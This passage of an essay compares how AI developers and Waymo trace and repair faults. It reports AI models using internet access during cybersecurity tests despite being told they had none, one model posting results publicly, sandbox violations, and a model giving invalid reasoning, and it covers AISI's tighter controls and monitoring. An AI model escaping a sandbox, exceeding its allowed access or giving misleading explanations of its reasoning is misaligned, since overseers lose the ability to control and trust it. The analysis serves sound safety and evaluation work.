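Harm from general-purpose models is also harder to contain. A self-driving taxi can only hit what is near it, and a company can test it on a closed track. The four Anthropic incidents happened during tests because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. AISI (2026) says that its own incident caused no real-world harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted publicly, but other people had already seen them and used the method in their own work. That was harmless, but it would not have been if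 the model had published something dangerous.

Companies can still restrict a release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. This is the nearest thing these models have to an operational design domain. It restricts users and subjects instead of streets and weather, and the boundary of a subject is much vaguer than that of a freeway. After the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026).

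The largest gap is in finding causes. Waymo could trace its school bus fault to a change in one release and to the order of two aims. OpenAI could say only that several changes to GPT-4o "may have played a part". A model's written reasoning can be a poor explanation, even though it looks like the log of a car's decisions. Mythos 5, for example, gave invalid reasons for thinking that real people were simulated. Developers can sometimes find a specific cause, as OpenAI's discovery about forgotten instructions shows, at least when they can test it by training the model to do better.

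If the cause of a fault is unknown, it is hard to tell whether a repair will last. Waymo can carry a hand-written rule about school buses from one software version to the next, but a developer who trains a new model has to teach it good behaviour again, then check that this behaviour extends to the model's new capabilities. A low rate of sandbox violations in Mythos 5.2 therefore does not guarantee a low rate in its successor.

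Repairs outside the model are more dependable. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reviewed their design. It then resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Like Waymo's withdrawal from the freeways, tighter controls can prevent harm even if nobody knows why a model misbehaves. But AISI had allowed internet access to give the models the tools a real attacker would have. Removing those tools makes the test safer but less realistic, and a less realistic test may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.
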